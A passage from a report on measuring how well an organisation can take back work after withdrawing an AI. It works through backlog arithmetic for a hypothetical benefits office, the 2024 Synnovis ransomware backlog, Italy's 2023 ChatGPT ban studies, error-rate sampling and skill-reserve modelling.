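| Mechanism | Systems that at least document it (of 38) | Reports of real use | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a saved state | 37 | 27 | 1 |
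| Rollback of the agent's own changes | 34 | 15 | 1 |
| Compensation for effects outside the system | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Human approval or interruption | 37 | 22 | 7 |
| Logs | 38 | 25 | 7 |

These figures are not failure rates, because in 98 of the 128 reports the only evidence from users was a complaint or query on the software site GitHub, and people rarely write one when everything has worked. The systems also mostly handle software, where undoing a change is easier than in a benefits office. Among the failures, one user who undid an agent's bad edit also lost their own unsaved work. Another found that rollback had reversed the main agent's changes but not those of the agents it had delegated work to.

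Logs have worked best of the mechanisms for repairing work afterwards, with no outright failures. They helped because people could read what had happened and repair the work themselves, which they can still do after the AI is gone. Resuming from a saved state is of little use when withdrawing an AI, because it restarts the agent the organisation has removed.

Compensation means taking a new action to offset one that has already had an effect elsewhere, such as refunding a mistaken charge. Three of the research prototypes had measured it, but none of the 38 harnesses and runtimes offered it for the effects of an agent's actions. Two of the 38 document something similar, but only for cleaning up after their own internal failures. Rollback can't undo the AI's promises to outsiders. It can return a claimant's file to Monday's version, but it can't retrieve the letter in which the AI told her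 she would be paid on Friday. Someone in the office has to find that letter in the log and decide whether to pay her or write to her again.

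## How fast a backlog grows and whether it can be cleared

The backlog is all the work that staff haven't finished, including work they must redo. Each day it changes by the number of claims that arrive minus the number that staff complete. If 1,000 claims arrive and staff complete 600, it grows by 400.

Spare capacity is the number of claims staff complete each day beyond the number that arrive. The time needed to clear a backlog is its size divided by spare capacity, so a backlog of 1,200 claims takes 12 working days to clear at a spare capacity of 100 a day. Without spare capacity, even a small backlog never clears. Most offices always have some work waiting, so only the amount above the usual level should count as backlog. In the benefits office, the AI decided every claim on the day it arrived, so the usual level is zero.

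### The backlog in the benefits office

In the ten-day drill, 1,000 claims arrive each day and the 50 staff gradually speed up.

| Day | Claims decided | Change in backlog | Backlog at end of day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | +400 | 400 |
| 2 | 650 | +350 | 750 |
| 3 | 700 | +300 | 1,050 |
| 4 | 750 | +250 | 1,300 |
| 5 | 800 | +200 | 1,500 |
| 6 | 850 | +150 | 1,650 |
| 7 | 900 | +100 | 1,750 |
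| 8 | 950 | +50 | 1,800 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,800 |
| 10 | 1,050 | −50 | 1,750 |

The backlog peaks at 1,800 claims at the end of day 8. Staff are by then deciding about 1,000 claims a day, so a claim that joins the end of the queue waits about 1.8 days. If output stays at 1,050 a day, staff decide 50 more claims a day than arrive, and the 1,750 claims left after day 9 take 35 more working days to clear. The office returns to same-day decisions on day 45, nine weeks after it switched the AI off, although its output had caught up with arrivals on day 9.

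Clearing time is very sensitive to the number of staff, because spare capacity is a small difference between two large numbers. The next table assumes each person speeds up as before and then stays at 21 claims a day.

| Staff at work | Claims decided a day from day 10 | Backlog after day 10 | Further working days to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 1,155 | 925 | 6 |
| 50 | 1,050 | 1,750 | 35 |
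| 48 | 1,008 | 2,080 | 260 |
| 47 | 987 | 2,245 | Never (grows by 13 a day) |
| 40 | 840 | 3,400 | Never (grows by 160 a day) |

With 48 staff the office needs another year, and with 47 it never catches up. With 40, the backlog reaches 6,600 claims after 30 working days, and a new claim then waits almost eight days. These staff numbers include only people at work, not everyone on the payroll. If the office employs 50 people and one in ten is ill or on leave on an average day, the other 45 decide 945 claims and the backlog grows by 55 a day. A drill for which everyone cancels their holidays will therefore overstate the office's capacity. A 5% increase in arrivals would also use up all the spare capacity of 50 staff at work.

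Inherited work lengthens the clearing time further. If the trusted point is three working days back, the office has 3,000 old decisions to add to its backlog. If each takes as long as a new claim, the peak rises to 4,800 and the clearing time after day 10 goes from 35 working days to 95. The office could leave the old decisions until last, but people the AI wrongly refused would then wait months for their money.

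Staff also add to the backlog through their own errors. At an error rate of 4%, they get 42 of their 1,050 daily decisions wrong. If half of those lead to appeals, and an appeal takes as long as a claim, spare capacity falls from 50 to 29 claims a day, and clearing the original 1,750 claims takes about 60 working days instead of 35.

### When the returning AI clears the backlog

If the returning AI can decide 3,000 claims a day, it will clear the 1,750 waiting claims by the end of day 11. That result measures the AI's speed, but after a real withdrawal the staff would have to clear the backlog without it.

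The office could instead give the new claims to the AI and leave the 1,750 old ones to the staff, who would finish them in less than two days. Their speed would also be little evidence that they could clear the backlog while handling new claims themselves, which would take them 35 days.

Keeping the AI switched off for another seven weeks to observe the clearing time would be hard to justify to the claimants. The office can more reasonably record the backlog just before the AI returns, calculate the clearing time from the spare capacity staff have shown, and then let the AI clear the queue. But in the ten-day drill, staff had spare capacity only on day 10. If they had decided 25 fewer claims that day, the same calculation would have given 71 days instead of 35. Running the drill for several more days at full speed would give a much firmer estimate, and the office should report a range.

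### The 2024 attack on London's pathology laboratories

A failure of ordinary computer systems, not of an AI, left hospitals and GPs in south-east London with a large backlog in 2024. On 3 June, criminals launched a ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs laboratories for two large hospital trusts and many GP surgeries. Ransomware is software that makes a victim's systems unusable until the victim pays. SYNLAB owns Synnovis jointly with the two trusts. Its *Cyber Attack Update* (2024) describes damage at every stage, from the machines that identify blood samples to the transmission of results. Staff went back to paper for many of these steps.

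NHS England's *Weekly Data* (2024) reports the laboratories' capacity and the care that the two trusts, King's College Hospital and Guy's and St Thomas', had to postpone. Selected weeks show how the recovery progressed.

| Week in 2024 | Testing capacity (% of normal) | Planned procedures postponed | Outpatient appointments postponed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–9 June | 10 | 814 | 900 |
| 10–16 June | 30 | 383 | 1,301 |
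| 24–30 June | 54 | 136 | 1,517 |
| 8–14 July | 54 | 71 | 1,028 |
| 22–28 July | 67 | 52 | 1,074 |
| 5–11 August | 85 | 13 | 53 |
| 12–18 August | 100 | 3 | 29 |

By late September the two trusts had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024). The weekly figures are provisional and add up to slightly more than these totals.

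As a rough estimate, the backlog formula puts the laboratories' shortfall over the first ten weeks at more than four and a half weeks of normal work, assuming doctors kept requesting tests at the usual rate and no other laboratory helped. The real backlog was smaller, because other laboratories took some of the tests and doctors requested fewer.

Capacity was back to 100% in the week of 12 August, but more than five weeks later Synnovis was still working through a backlog of non-urgent tests for GPs. The formula suggests one reason, which is that a laboratory that can do only its normal amount of work keeps up with new requests but has no capacity left for old ones. GP testing also moved back to Synnovis in stages during August and September, which may have contributed.

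The length of the recovery depends on the end point chosen, as it does in the benefits office. Testing capacity took 11 weeks to recover. The blood transfusion systems at Guy's and St Thomas' took about 17 weeks, based on the chief executive's message to staff on 1 October that they were working again, which Digital Health News' *Blood transfusion IT systems restored at Guy’s and St Thomas’* (2024) reported. NHS England's later *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025) reports that Synnovis had restored all its services by December 2024 and describes the disruption to patients as over.

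A supplier can restore its service while one of its customers still relies on manual work. The Record's *Ransomware attack continues to disrupt healthcare in London nearly two years later* (2026) found that South London and Maudsley, a mental health trust, was still using paper and uploading results by hand. The trust estimated in early January 2026 that 161,560 pathology reports had been late in reaching patients' records. It had also logged 122 safety incidents involving results that were wrong, late or missing.

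The Synnovis figures show that a service can remain well short of normal for weeks even with outside help, and that its backlog can outlast the repair. Capacity rose largely because technicians rebuilt the systems, and the staff knew the systems would return, so the figures don't show how well people can replace a machine permanently.

### The costs of triage, overtime and borrowed staff

An organisation with a growing backlog can do urgent work first, ask its staff to work longer or borrow people from elsewhere. These can all be sensible, but each moves some of the harm to someone else, and the drill's report should include that harm.

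Triage, taking cases in order of urgency, changes who waits without reducing the backlog. Suppose 200 of the benefits office's 1,000 daily claims are urgent and staff decide them the same day. At the peak, all 1,800 waiting claims are ordinary. Staff have time for only about 800 of those a day, so the wait for an ordinary claim rises from 1.8 days to 2.25. If the backlog keeps growing, some ordinary claims become urgent because the claimants run out of money. The office should therefore report waiting times separately for urgent and ordinary claims.

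In the first week after the Synnovis attack, half of the remaining testing capacity was reserved for the two big hospital trusts. NHS England reported that by 20 June the laboratories were accepting GPs' requests for the main kinds of blood test only if they were urgent. Between the first week and the fourth, the number of planned procedures postponed each week fell from 814 to 136, but the number of outpatient appointments postponed rose from 900 to 1,517. This suggests that the hospitals prioritised operations over outpatient appointments.

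Some of the laboratories' backlog moved to GPs. NHS South East London told surgeries in *Synnovis Incident* (2024) that they would receive lists of unprocessed tests. For each patient, a clinician had to read the notes, decide whether the patient still needed the test and, if so, request it again. The health service paid surgeries £31 per patient, about £420,000 in all, which implies roughly 13,500 patients. The reviews removed unnecessary tests from the backlog without anyone doing them, but each remaining test now required a review, a new request and often a new blood sample.

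Long waits also put patients at risk. King's College Hospital confirmed that one patient died unexpectedly during the disruption and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors, according to BBC News' *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025). The trust told The Record that it could not determine whether the attack directly affected the outcome. The Health Service Journal, which the BBC cites, counted nearly 600 incidents linked to the attack. Patient care suffered in 170 of them, with one case of severe harm and 14 of moderate harm.

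Borrowed staff can clear a backlog quickly, but their own office's work may pile up while they are away. If ten experienced caseworkers join the benefits office after day 10 and each decides 21 claims a day, spare capacity rises from 50 to 260 claims a day and the backlog clears in seven working days instead of 35. If the lending office had no spare capacity, it has 1,470 claims of its own waiting by then, so most of the backlog has moved there. Borrowing staff is worthwhile if the lending office's claims are less urgent or if it had people to spare. It may not be possible if both offices used the same AI and lost it on the same day.

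After the Synnovis attack, SYNLAB brought in clinical and IT staff from its laboratories elsewhere in Britain and abroad (McDonald, 2024, *Clinical and IT staff called in to increase Synnovis capability after hack*). Other hospitals took some of the patients, and the weekly figures list 191 donated organs that went to other trusts. Because the affected trusts could not match blood to patients in the usual way, they relied on type O blood, which is safe for almost everyone. NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack* says that this contributed to a national shortage, which NHS England also blamed on a summer fall in donations. On 25 July the blood service asked hospitals across the country to keep type O for essential cases.

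Overtime has a large effect when an office is only just keeping up. If all 50 staff in the benefits office work one extra hour a day at the same speed, output rises from 1,050 to about 1,180 and the clearing time falls from 35 working days to about ten. With 40 staff, the same hour brings output to only 945, so the backlog still grows. Overtime is a burden on staff, and it also harms claimants if tired people make more mistakes. A drill that relies on overtime should report the extra hours, because otherwise the office will underestimate how many people it needs.

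Overtime can also indicate that an organisation has little spare capacity even while its AI is working. In June 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced an AI voice bot that asks callers what they need and directs them to the right person (iTnews, *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*). In July the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, and in August it reversed the decision. It had claimed that the bot was saving 2,000 calls a week, but according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, calls were increasing, and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones.

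The evidence on call volumes is incomplete because none of the accounts cited here includes call records. In Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*, the bank admits that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" but doesn't mention call volumes. The union says managers admitted failing to allow for an increase in calls lasting several months. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, citing the Australian Financial Review, also reports that the bank conceded calls had risen. Both sides could be right, since the bot might have reduced calls by 2,000 a week while other calls rose by more.

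The bank reversed the job cuts, and the reports don't say that it removed the bot, so the case doesn't show how long staff would need to take the calls back. It is more useful as a warning about when to make such cuts. If the union's account is right, the bank was about to lose 45 people while the rest were already working overtime, and withdrawing the bot would have added its calls to their workload.

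### Work that never reaches the queue

A queue contains only the work that someone has requested and staff have recorded as waiting. It omits the hidden backlog of tasks that people drop, put off or never request because they know the service is slow. Leaving these tasks out can make a drill look much better than it was.

Suppose news of the benefits office's drill gets out and 50 people a day decide to apply later. Arrivals fall to 950 a day, so the backlog after day 10 is 1,250 instead of 1,750, and spare capacity seems to be 100 a day instead of 50. The calculated clearing time falls from 35 working days to 12.5, although the staff have done the same work and the 500 people who delayed will still apply. Staff can produce a similar effect by marking difficult claims as "waiting for documents" if the office leaves those out of its count.

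After the Synnovis attack, NHS South East London gave GPs wording to tell patients that regular blood tests for people on certain medicines might be reduced or paused. Hospitals also suspended the optional HIV and hepatitis tests offered in emergency departments. Tests that nobody requests don't appear in a laboratory's queue or among the postponed appointments. The official total of 10,152 postponed appointments also covers only the two worst-hit trusts. Another trust, Lewisham and Greenwich, told The Record of more than 11,000 cancelled appointments, though the trusts counted differently.

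The closest evidence about AI comes from a small diary study at KAIST, a South Korean university. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten frequent users of language models to work without them for four consecutive working days. Participants wrote a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use a model and a reflection each evening, then had an interview of about an hour at the end.

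Several participants had dropped or postponed work. One stopped organising information, a task she would normally have given to a model. Another admitted that she had "been putting things off" and would start on them now that the study was over. She had also stopped polishing her English emails to her professor, which saved time by lowering the standard. Some people adjusted their schedules or worked overtime because finding material took longer than they expected. In an office, a manager who counted only finished tasks would have missed most of these changes.

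The study can't show how common such behaviour is. Six of the ten participants were students, all were in South Korea, and Oh and colleagues chose them because they depended heavily on the models. The 200 diary entries don't measure how often people missed the AI, because each person had to write at least five a day for four days, which comes to 200 in total. The researchers relied mainly on the interviews and did not measure how much work anyone completed. Four days is also short enough for people to wait until they can use the AI again.

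One participant said she would not have joined the study if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Staff can similarly avoid hard cases in a drill by finishing them with the AI the week before. The benefits office can check for this by comparing the number and difficulty of claims during the drill with those in the weeks before and after. It can also ask staff on the last day of the drill to list everything they have put off, and add those tasks to the backlog.

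## Error rates and loss of quality after the handover

Staff can shrink a backlog by deciding claims carelessly, so the benefits office also has to measure quality loss, the fall in the standard of output after the handover. The same decisions can look like a failure or a success depending on the baseline, the performance with which the office compares its staff.

### Three baselines

Suppose independent reviewers check a random 800 of the 8,250 claims that staff decided during the ten-day drill and find 28 wrong, or 3.5%. Before the drill, the office had decided that claimants could accept an error rate of at most 5%.

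| Baseline | Error rate | Result for staff at 3.5% |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's present performance | 2% | Worse, with 15 more wrong decisions per 1,000 claims |
| People's performance before the AI | 4% | Slightly better |
| The minimum that claimants can accept | 5% at most | Good enough |

Comparing the staff's work with the AI's measures what claimants lose when the office withdraws the AI. Comparing it with the work of the people who used to do the job indicates whether current staff are as good. Only the comparison with the minimum is direct evidence of whether the function counts as reclaimed, because the definition requires quality to stay within stated limits.

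The AI's current performance can be too low a standard for staff as well as too high. If the office withdraws the AI because a fault has raised its error rate to 8%, staff with an error rate of 3.5% look like an improvement, even though the AI normally makes fewer errors than they do. The office should state which period its figure for the AI covers.

Old error rates for human staff may not be comparable either. The entitlement rules may have changed, and staff then had daily practice at deciding claims. The office may also have counted only the mistakes that claimants appealed against, in which case the true rate was above 4%.

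If no figures survive, the office has to ask some of its present staff to work unaided, and they may not want to. METR (2026), a research organisation, had this problem in an experiment it began in August 2025 on how much AI tools speed up software developers. It reports that significantly more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. As a result, the experiment probably underestimated the benefit of the tools. An office that runs its drill with volunteers could similarly overestimate how well its staff work unaided, because the people who depend most on the AI would stay away, so it should pick the participants by lot.

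### When the AI keeps improving

If the AI is the baseline, people look worse every time it improves. Suppose staff get 3.5% of claims wrong, and the next version of the AI cuts its own error rate from 2% to 0.5%. Staff go from making 1.75 times as many errors as the AI to making seven times as many, although their work hasn't changed. An office that upgrades its AI every year would fail each drill by a wider margin. Its managers might conclude that they can never withdraw the AI, or that drills are a waste of time.

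Using the minimum that claimants can accept as the standard avoids this problem, since that minimum doesn't rise just because a better AI exists. But a better AI can change what people need. Suppose the office made 40 wrong decisions a day before the AI, and its appeals team could handle them. If it has since cut the team to suit the AI's 20, the team can't handle 35 a day, even though it once handled 40. The office then has a good reason to demand fewer errors, or to rebuild the appeals team before it withdraws the AI. It should write that reason down, so that "the AI does better" doesn't become the reason by default.

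The other two baselines still belong in the report of the drill. The gap between staff and the AI shows how many more decisions would be wrong after a withdrawal, and managers need to know this when they choose between repairing a faulty AI and removing it. A gap between staff and their predecessors can be an early warning. Staff who get 4.8% of decisions wrong are within the limit of 5%, but they are doing worse than people did before the AI arrived and may be over the limit at the next drill.

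### The Resilience Stress Test

Shaoshan Liu's Resilience Stress Test, which he sets out in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, is a general way of expressing performance against a baseline. If q₀ is performance before the disturbance and q(t) is performance at time t, then normalised performance is p(t) = q(t)/q₀. A value of 1 means no change and 0.6 means that 60% of the earlier performance remains. Three numbers summarise what happens next:

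- D, the deepest loss, is 1 minus the lowest value of p.
- L, the average loss, is the average of 1 − p over the whole period of observation. Any time spent above the baseline counts as zero loss, so a good day can't cancel a bad one.
- FR, the preserved function, is 1 − L.

In the chess data that Shaoshan Liu reanalysed, players chose a move, saw an AI's advice and then made a final choice. For one group, the quality of the advice fell from 80% to 20% after the twentieth of 30 trials. Those players made good final choices in 69.6% of trials 11 to 20, 20.8% of the next five and 32.8% of the last five. Relative to the 69.6% baseline, the losses are 0.701 and 0.529, so D is 0.701, L is 0.615 and FR is 0.385. Of the players whose own baseline was high enough for the calculation, only 8.3% got back to 90% of it in the last five trials. If the baseline covers all of the first 20 trials instead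 of the second ten, FR rises to 0.443 for the same moves.

The experiment tests how people respond to bad AI advice, not how they work without AI, so an FR of 0.385 does not predict their performance after a withdrawal. The same calculation can still be used for withdrawals, and Shaoshan Liu suggests applying it to whole organisations, where the aim would be to preserve the continuity of an AI-supported service.

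In the benefits office, output on day 1 is 60% of normal, so D is 0.40. The daily loss then falls by 0.05 a day to 0.05 on day 8, and is zero on days 9 and 10. The average loss over the ten days is 0.18, so FR is 0.82. The daily shortfalls add up to 1,800 claims, which equals the peak backlog because normal output equals the number of claims that arrive.

An FR of 0.82 means little unless the office also reports how long it measured performance. If staff had carried on at 1,050 claims a day for another ten days, L would have halved to 0.09 and FR would have risen to 0.91, with no change in the first fortnight. FR is also insensitive to errors. Even if the office counted only correct decisions, of which the AI makes 980 a day, FR would be 0.82 if staff got 2% wrong, like the AI, and 0.76 if they got 10% wrong. The slow start accounts for most of the loss in both cases, so errors need a separate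 limit.

People who do badly after a disturbance may already have been struggling before it, as a trip-planning study in the same work illustrates. In the study, 258 participants answered, saw the AI's advice and answered again, in six versions of the task that differed in complexity and in the kind of uncertainty. Where the advice was wrong, the share of correct final answers ranged from 21% to 72% between versions. The first answers had varied in much the same way, so this range is not strong evidence that some versions made people vulnerable to bad advice. On average, 47.3% of answers were correct before the advice and 45.7% after it, and once Shaoshan Liu allowed for the first answers, complexity had no clear effect.

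The benefits office can make the same mistake with its difficult claims. If staff get 8% of disability claims wrong in the drill, a manager may think they can't decide those claims without the AI, when people have always got about 8% of them wrong. The office should compare the error rate for each type of claim with the earlier rate for that type.

### What a sample of decisions can prove

Reviewers can't recheck every claim, so they estimate the error rate from a sample. A cautious office will also want to know how high the true rate could plausibly be, for which the usual measure is the one-sided 95% upper bound. If the true rate were above this bound, a sample with so few errors would turn up less than 5% of the time.

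| Claims checked | Wrong | Rate in the sample | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 14 | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| 800 | 28 | 3.5% | 4.8% |

Checking 800 claims lets the office rule out a staff error rate above the 5% limit, which it can't do with 400 claims and the same error rate in the sample. The larger sample doesn't prove that staff have improved on the old rate of 4%, since their true rate could be as high as 4.8%. It does indicate that their error rate is higher than the AI's 2%, because the corresponding lower bound is about 2.5%.

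An office that checks a small sample and requires the upper bound on the error rate to be below 5% will often fail a team that meets the limit. A team with a true error rate of 3.5% will pass about 35% of the time with a sample of 400 claims, about 62% with 800, and about 90% with 1,600. If the office looks only at the rate in the sample, it will sometimes pass a team that is over the limit.

Checking 800 claims at 40 minutes each takes 533 hours, or 67 working days for one person. The reviewers also have to come from outside the drill, because using people from the drill would add to the backlog being measured.

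The sample should cover all ten days, because staff who are relearning a job probably make more mistakes at the start, and an office that checks only the last two days will miss them. Reviewers should not know who made each decision. The office can mix in some of the AI's decisions from the week before the handover, so that reviewers can't assume staff made all of them. This also gives a current error rate for the AI, judged by the same reviewers to the same standard.

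### Grave errors and late errors

An error rate counts an underpayment of £2 the same as a refusal that leaves a family without food. Suppose five of the AI's 20 errors per 1,000 claims are grave, compared with two of the staff's 35. If the office counts a grave error as three minor ones, the AI scores 30 and the staff score 39, which is worse. At a weight of ten, the staff do better, with 53 against the AI's 65. The two sides tie at a weight of six. Measurement can't determine the right weight, and an office that chooses it after the drill can decide which side does better. Setting separate limits for grave and minor errors at least makes the choice visible.

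Grave errors are hard to count because they are rare. If reviewers check 300 claims and find no grave errors, the upper bound on the rate is about 1%. (When a sample contains no errors, the upper bound is roughly three divided by the sample size.) In an office that handles 1,000 claims a day, a 1% rate would mean ten grave errors a day. If staff make two grave errors per 1,000 claims, a check of 300 claims would find none about 55% of the time. To show that grave errors affect at most one claim in 1,000, reviewers would need to check about 3,000 claims and find none.

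The office can review fewer claims by sampling only the decisions where grave errors can occur. If all grave errors are wrongful refusals, and staff refuse 100 of every 1,000 claims, reviewers can sample only refusals. If they find no grave errors in 300 refusals, the upper bound on the grave error rate is 1% of refusals, or one in 1,000 of all claims. This takes a tenth as many reviews as reaching the same bound by sampling from all claims.

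Quality can fall even when staff make no errors. Staff in a hurry may explain a refusal in one line where the AI wrote a page, much as a participant in the diary study by Oh and colleagues stopped polishing her emails. Reviewers can grade the explanations separately.

An office discovers many mistakes only when someone complains. At an error rate of 3.5%, staff make about 290 wrong decisions in the drill. Even if half of those eventually lead to appeals, hardly any appeals will have arrived by day 10, so an office that counts appeals will report almost no errors. Comparing last week's decisions by staff with last year's decisions by the AI will also make staff look better, because the AI's decisions have had a year to attract appeals. The office should compare decisions of the same age, treat the first result as provisional and report again after the period for appeals has ended. Even then,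 appeals will reveal few overpayments, because people who were overpaid rarely complain.

### Testing staff with planted errors

After a withdrawal, people may also have to find mistakes or fraud that the AI used to catch. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) proposes testing this ability with methods from signal detection theory. Reviewers get a set of cases, some with a known error and some without. The hit rate is the share of faulty cases they flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases they flag. Both rates are needed because a reviewer who flags every case has a perfect hit rate.

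The index d′ ("d-prime") combines the two:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(5%) is −1.645 and z(20%) is −0.842. A reviewer who guesses has a d′ of zero, and the higher the d′, the better the reviewer can tell faulty cases from sound ones.

In a simulated example, Gan and Gan describe an organisation that has lost its automated checker. Its people detect 50% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5%, so d′ is 0 + 1.645 = 1.645. The organisation then tells them to flag anything doubtful and accepts a false-alarm rate of 20%. If their ability stays the same, z(hit rate) becomes 1.645 − 0.842 = 0.803, so the hit rate rises from 50% to 78.9% with no gain in skill.

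Stricter checking delays more honest claims. If 50 of the benefits office's 1,000 daily claims conceal some income, stricter checking finds 39 of them instead of 25, but staff also hold 190 honest claims instead of 48. Clearing the extra 142 at 40 minutes each takes 95 hours, or a full working day for 12 people. An office that reports only its hit rate could therefore seem to have preserved its quality even though its backlog has grown.

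Natural errors are often too rare for a test, so Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in cases that reviewers haven't seen and that someone has checked for other errors. The result applies only to the kinds of error planted, since staff who reliably spot forged payslips may still miss an undeclared partner. The cases should also resemble those that staff would handle if the AI were withdrawn, which may be unfamiliar if the AI failed because the work had changed. The benefits office should plant errors in copies of closed files, so that no claimant loses money because of a test.

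These tests need many cases too. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of d′ in the example is about 0.25, so the true d′ could plausibly lie between about 1.15 and 2.15, and detection at a false-alarm rate of 5% between 31% and 69%. Raising the number of sound cases to 400 lowers the standard error to 0.16. The method also assumes that sound and faulty cases look equally varied to the reviewer, which the organiser can check. It doesn't measure speed, so a reviewer who finds every forged payslip but spends three hours on each file will score very well.

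Gan and Gan recommend testing people with the AI, people without it and the AI alone, all on the same cases. In their model, the squared d′ values of independent sources of evidence add together. People in the example reach a squared d′ of 8.96 with the AI checker and 2.71 without it, so the checker adds 6.25. If the checker scored more than 6.25 on its own, people would be wasting some of its evidence, perhaps because they defer to it even when they could see that it is wrong, or because the two sources overlap. Repeating the AI's own test on fresh cases while it is still in use can also reveal an unnoticed decline, which helps establish the trusted point.

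### Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT

The evidence so far on errors after a withdrawal comes from models, laboratory tasks and invented numbers. The nearest thing to a field test is Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which the national data protection authority imposed over privacy concerns at the end of March 2023 and lifted four weeks later. People in nearby countries kept their access, so researchers could compare them with people in Italy.

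Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 people in Italy, Austria, France and Spain who used GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. They compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it. They then subtracted the change in the other countries from the change in Italy, to cancel out anything that affected all four alike, such as the approach of Easter. Overall they found no clear effect on the amount or quality of work, except that Italians closed fewer issues, which are reports of bugs and other problems.

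Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, got more work done without ChatGPT. Project owners also accepted a larger share of these users' proposed changes. One explanation is that these users couldn't tell when ChatGPT's answers were wrong, but Kreitmeir and Raschky can't rule out that ChatGPT was simply a distraction. The improvement was largest in the first two days and then shrank.

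The 2024 paper replaces an earlier analysis of the ban by the same researchers, which reached a very different result. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) estimated that Italian users' output fell by around 50% for two business days and then returned to normal, and suggested that people had spent the time getting round the ban. Such a large difference between two analyses of one event suggests that the result depends heavily on which users and activities the researchers count.

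Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the four weeks of Italy's ChatGPT ban and the four after it. They measured productivity as the sum of new projects, code changes and proposals to merge code. Productivity in Italy fell by 6.4% during the ban. Among novices, the quarter of users with the newest accounts, it fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back. More experienced users showed no significant change. The fall was clearest in the first and last weeks of the ban, so the Italians did not adapt steadily, unlike the staff in the benefits office.

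One study found that inexperienced programmers did better without ChatGPT, and the other found that they did worse. Bonabi and colleagues got similar results when they looked only at the first week of the ban, so the other study's four-day window probably doesn't explain the disagreement. They also defined novices more narrowly and used different comparison countries, but neither difference clearly accounts for the opposite results, and the disagreement remains unresolved.

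Neither study counted errors. More code changes can mean more progress or more repairs to bad code, and whether a project owner accepts a proposal depends on the owner as well as on the code. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured quality more directly in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by comparing forecasts of companies' earnings with the earnings later reported. During the ban, financial analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and forecasts became less accurate. The negative effects were stronger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more like the work of an AI. This is the best sign from the ban that quality can fall along with output.

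The ban was an imperfect test of withdrawing AI. *AI and jobs*, a review of research on AI and employment by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), points out that the ban was short, that some of the GitHub users may never have used ChatGPT, and that others may have evaded the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location. GitHub's own coding assistant, Copilot, also stayed available, although Bonabi and colleagues found similar effects in programming languages that it did and didn't support, which suggests that few people switched to it. Kreitmeir and Raschky describe two other chatbots, Claude and Bard, as still accessible during the ban, but Bonabi and colleagues give later dates for their release in Europe.

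Italy's block on ChatGPT differs from a withdrawal drill most in how much people had relied on the AI. ChatGPT had been public for only four months, and it helped programmers and analysts with work they were still doing themselves. Staff whose AI has decided every claim for two years have lost much more practice, so the small effects in Italy are not a reason to expect small effects for them.

The benefits office can still copy the design of these studies by comparing itself with a second office that keeps its AI during the drill. Suppose errors rise from 2% to 3.5% in the drill office, while unusually difficult claims that fortnight raise them from 2% to 2.3% in the second office. The withdrawal of the AI then accounts for about 1.2 percentage points of the drill office's 1.5-point increase.

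## How long people can keep the function running

Staff who resume a function may still be unable to sustain it. In the benefits office, day 10 is the first day on which staff decide more claims than arrive, and the drill ends that evening. A real withdrawal may last months, and fatigue and staff shortages can take more than two weeks to appear. Skills fade mostly between withdrawals, while the AI is doing the work.

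### What can fail after the first fortnight

Tired staff work more slowly, make more mistakes and may resign. Losing just a few people would make the benefits office's backlog grow, because its 50 staff decide only 50 more claims a day than arrive. Suppose one person leaves after day 25, another after day 40 and a third after day 55, and nobody replaces them. Managers would see the backlog fall for nine weeks, from 1,750 claims after day 10 to 445 after day 55, and then grow by 13 claims a day.

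The office may also depend on a few experts. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 daily claims involve foreign income, and only three people can decide them. Each can decide 12 a day, so together they can decide 36, which is enough. If one takes a two-week holiday, the other two can decide only 24 a day, and 60 of these claims pile up. If one resigns, the backlog keeps growing. The office's total output barely changes in either case, so a manager has to count each type of claim separately to notice.

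A similar shortage can develop even while an organisation is recruiting quickly. Gan and Gan give the example of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose by 59.8% and the number of listed reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help reach decisions, rose by only 31.9%, so submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1.

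The 50 staff also had other duties before the drill. If ten of them together normally handle 20 appeals a day, 200 appeals are waiting after ten days. By day 45, when the office has cleared its claims, 900 are waiting. Staff may also stop training new colleagues. This does no visible harm at first, but later the office has nobody trained to replace the people who leave. When staff list the work they put off during a drill, they should include these duties and how long each can wait.

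### The reserve of skill at the moment of withdrawal

The capability reserve is the unaided skill an organisation holds when the AI is withdrawn. Gan and Gan model it as a stock that shrinks when people don't practise and grows with practice and training. Training takes time to work, so an organisation that starts training after a withdrawal has to rely on its existing skill in the meantime.

Suppose the work requires a skill level of 1, staff keep 90% of their skill from one period to the next, and new training first helps four periods after the interruption begins. The existing skill has to be enough for the first period and the three after it. Staff who start at exactly 1 fall to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729, so they are below the requirement from the second period onwards. To be still at 1 in the fourth period, they must start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.372. In general, if K is the required skill,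 q the share that survives each period and L the number of periods until new training helps:

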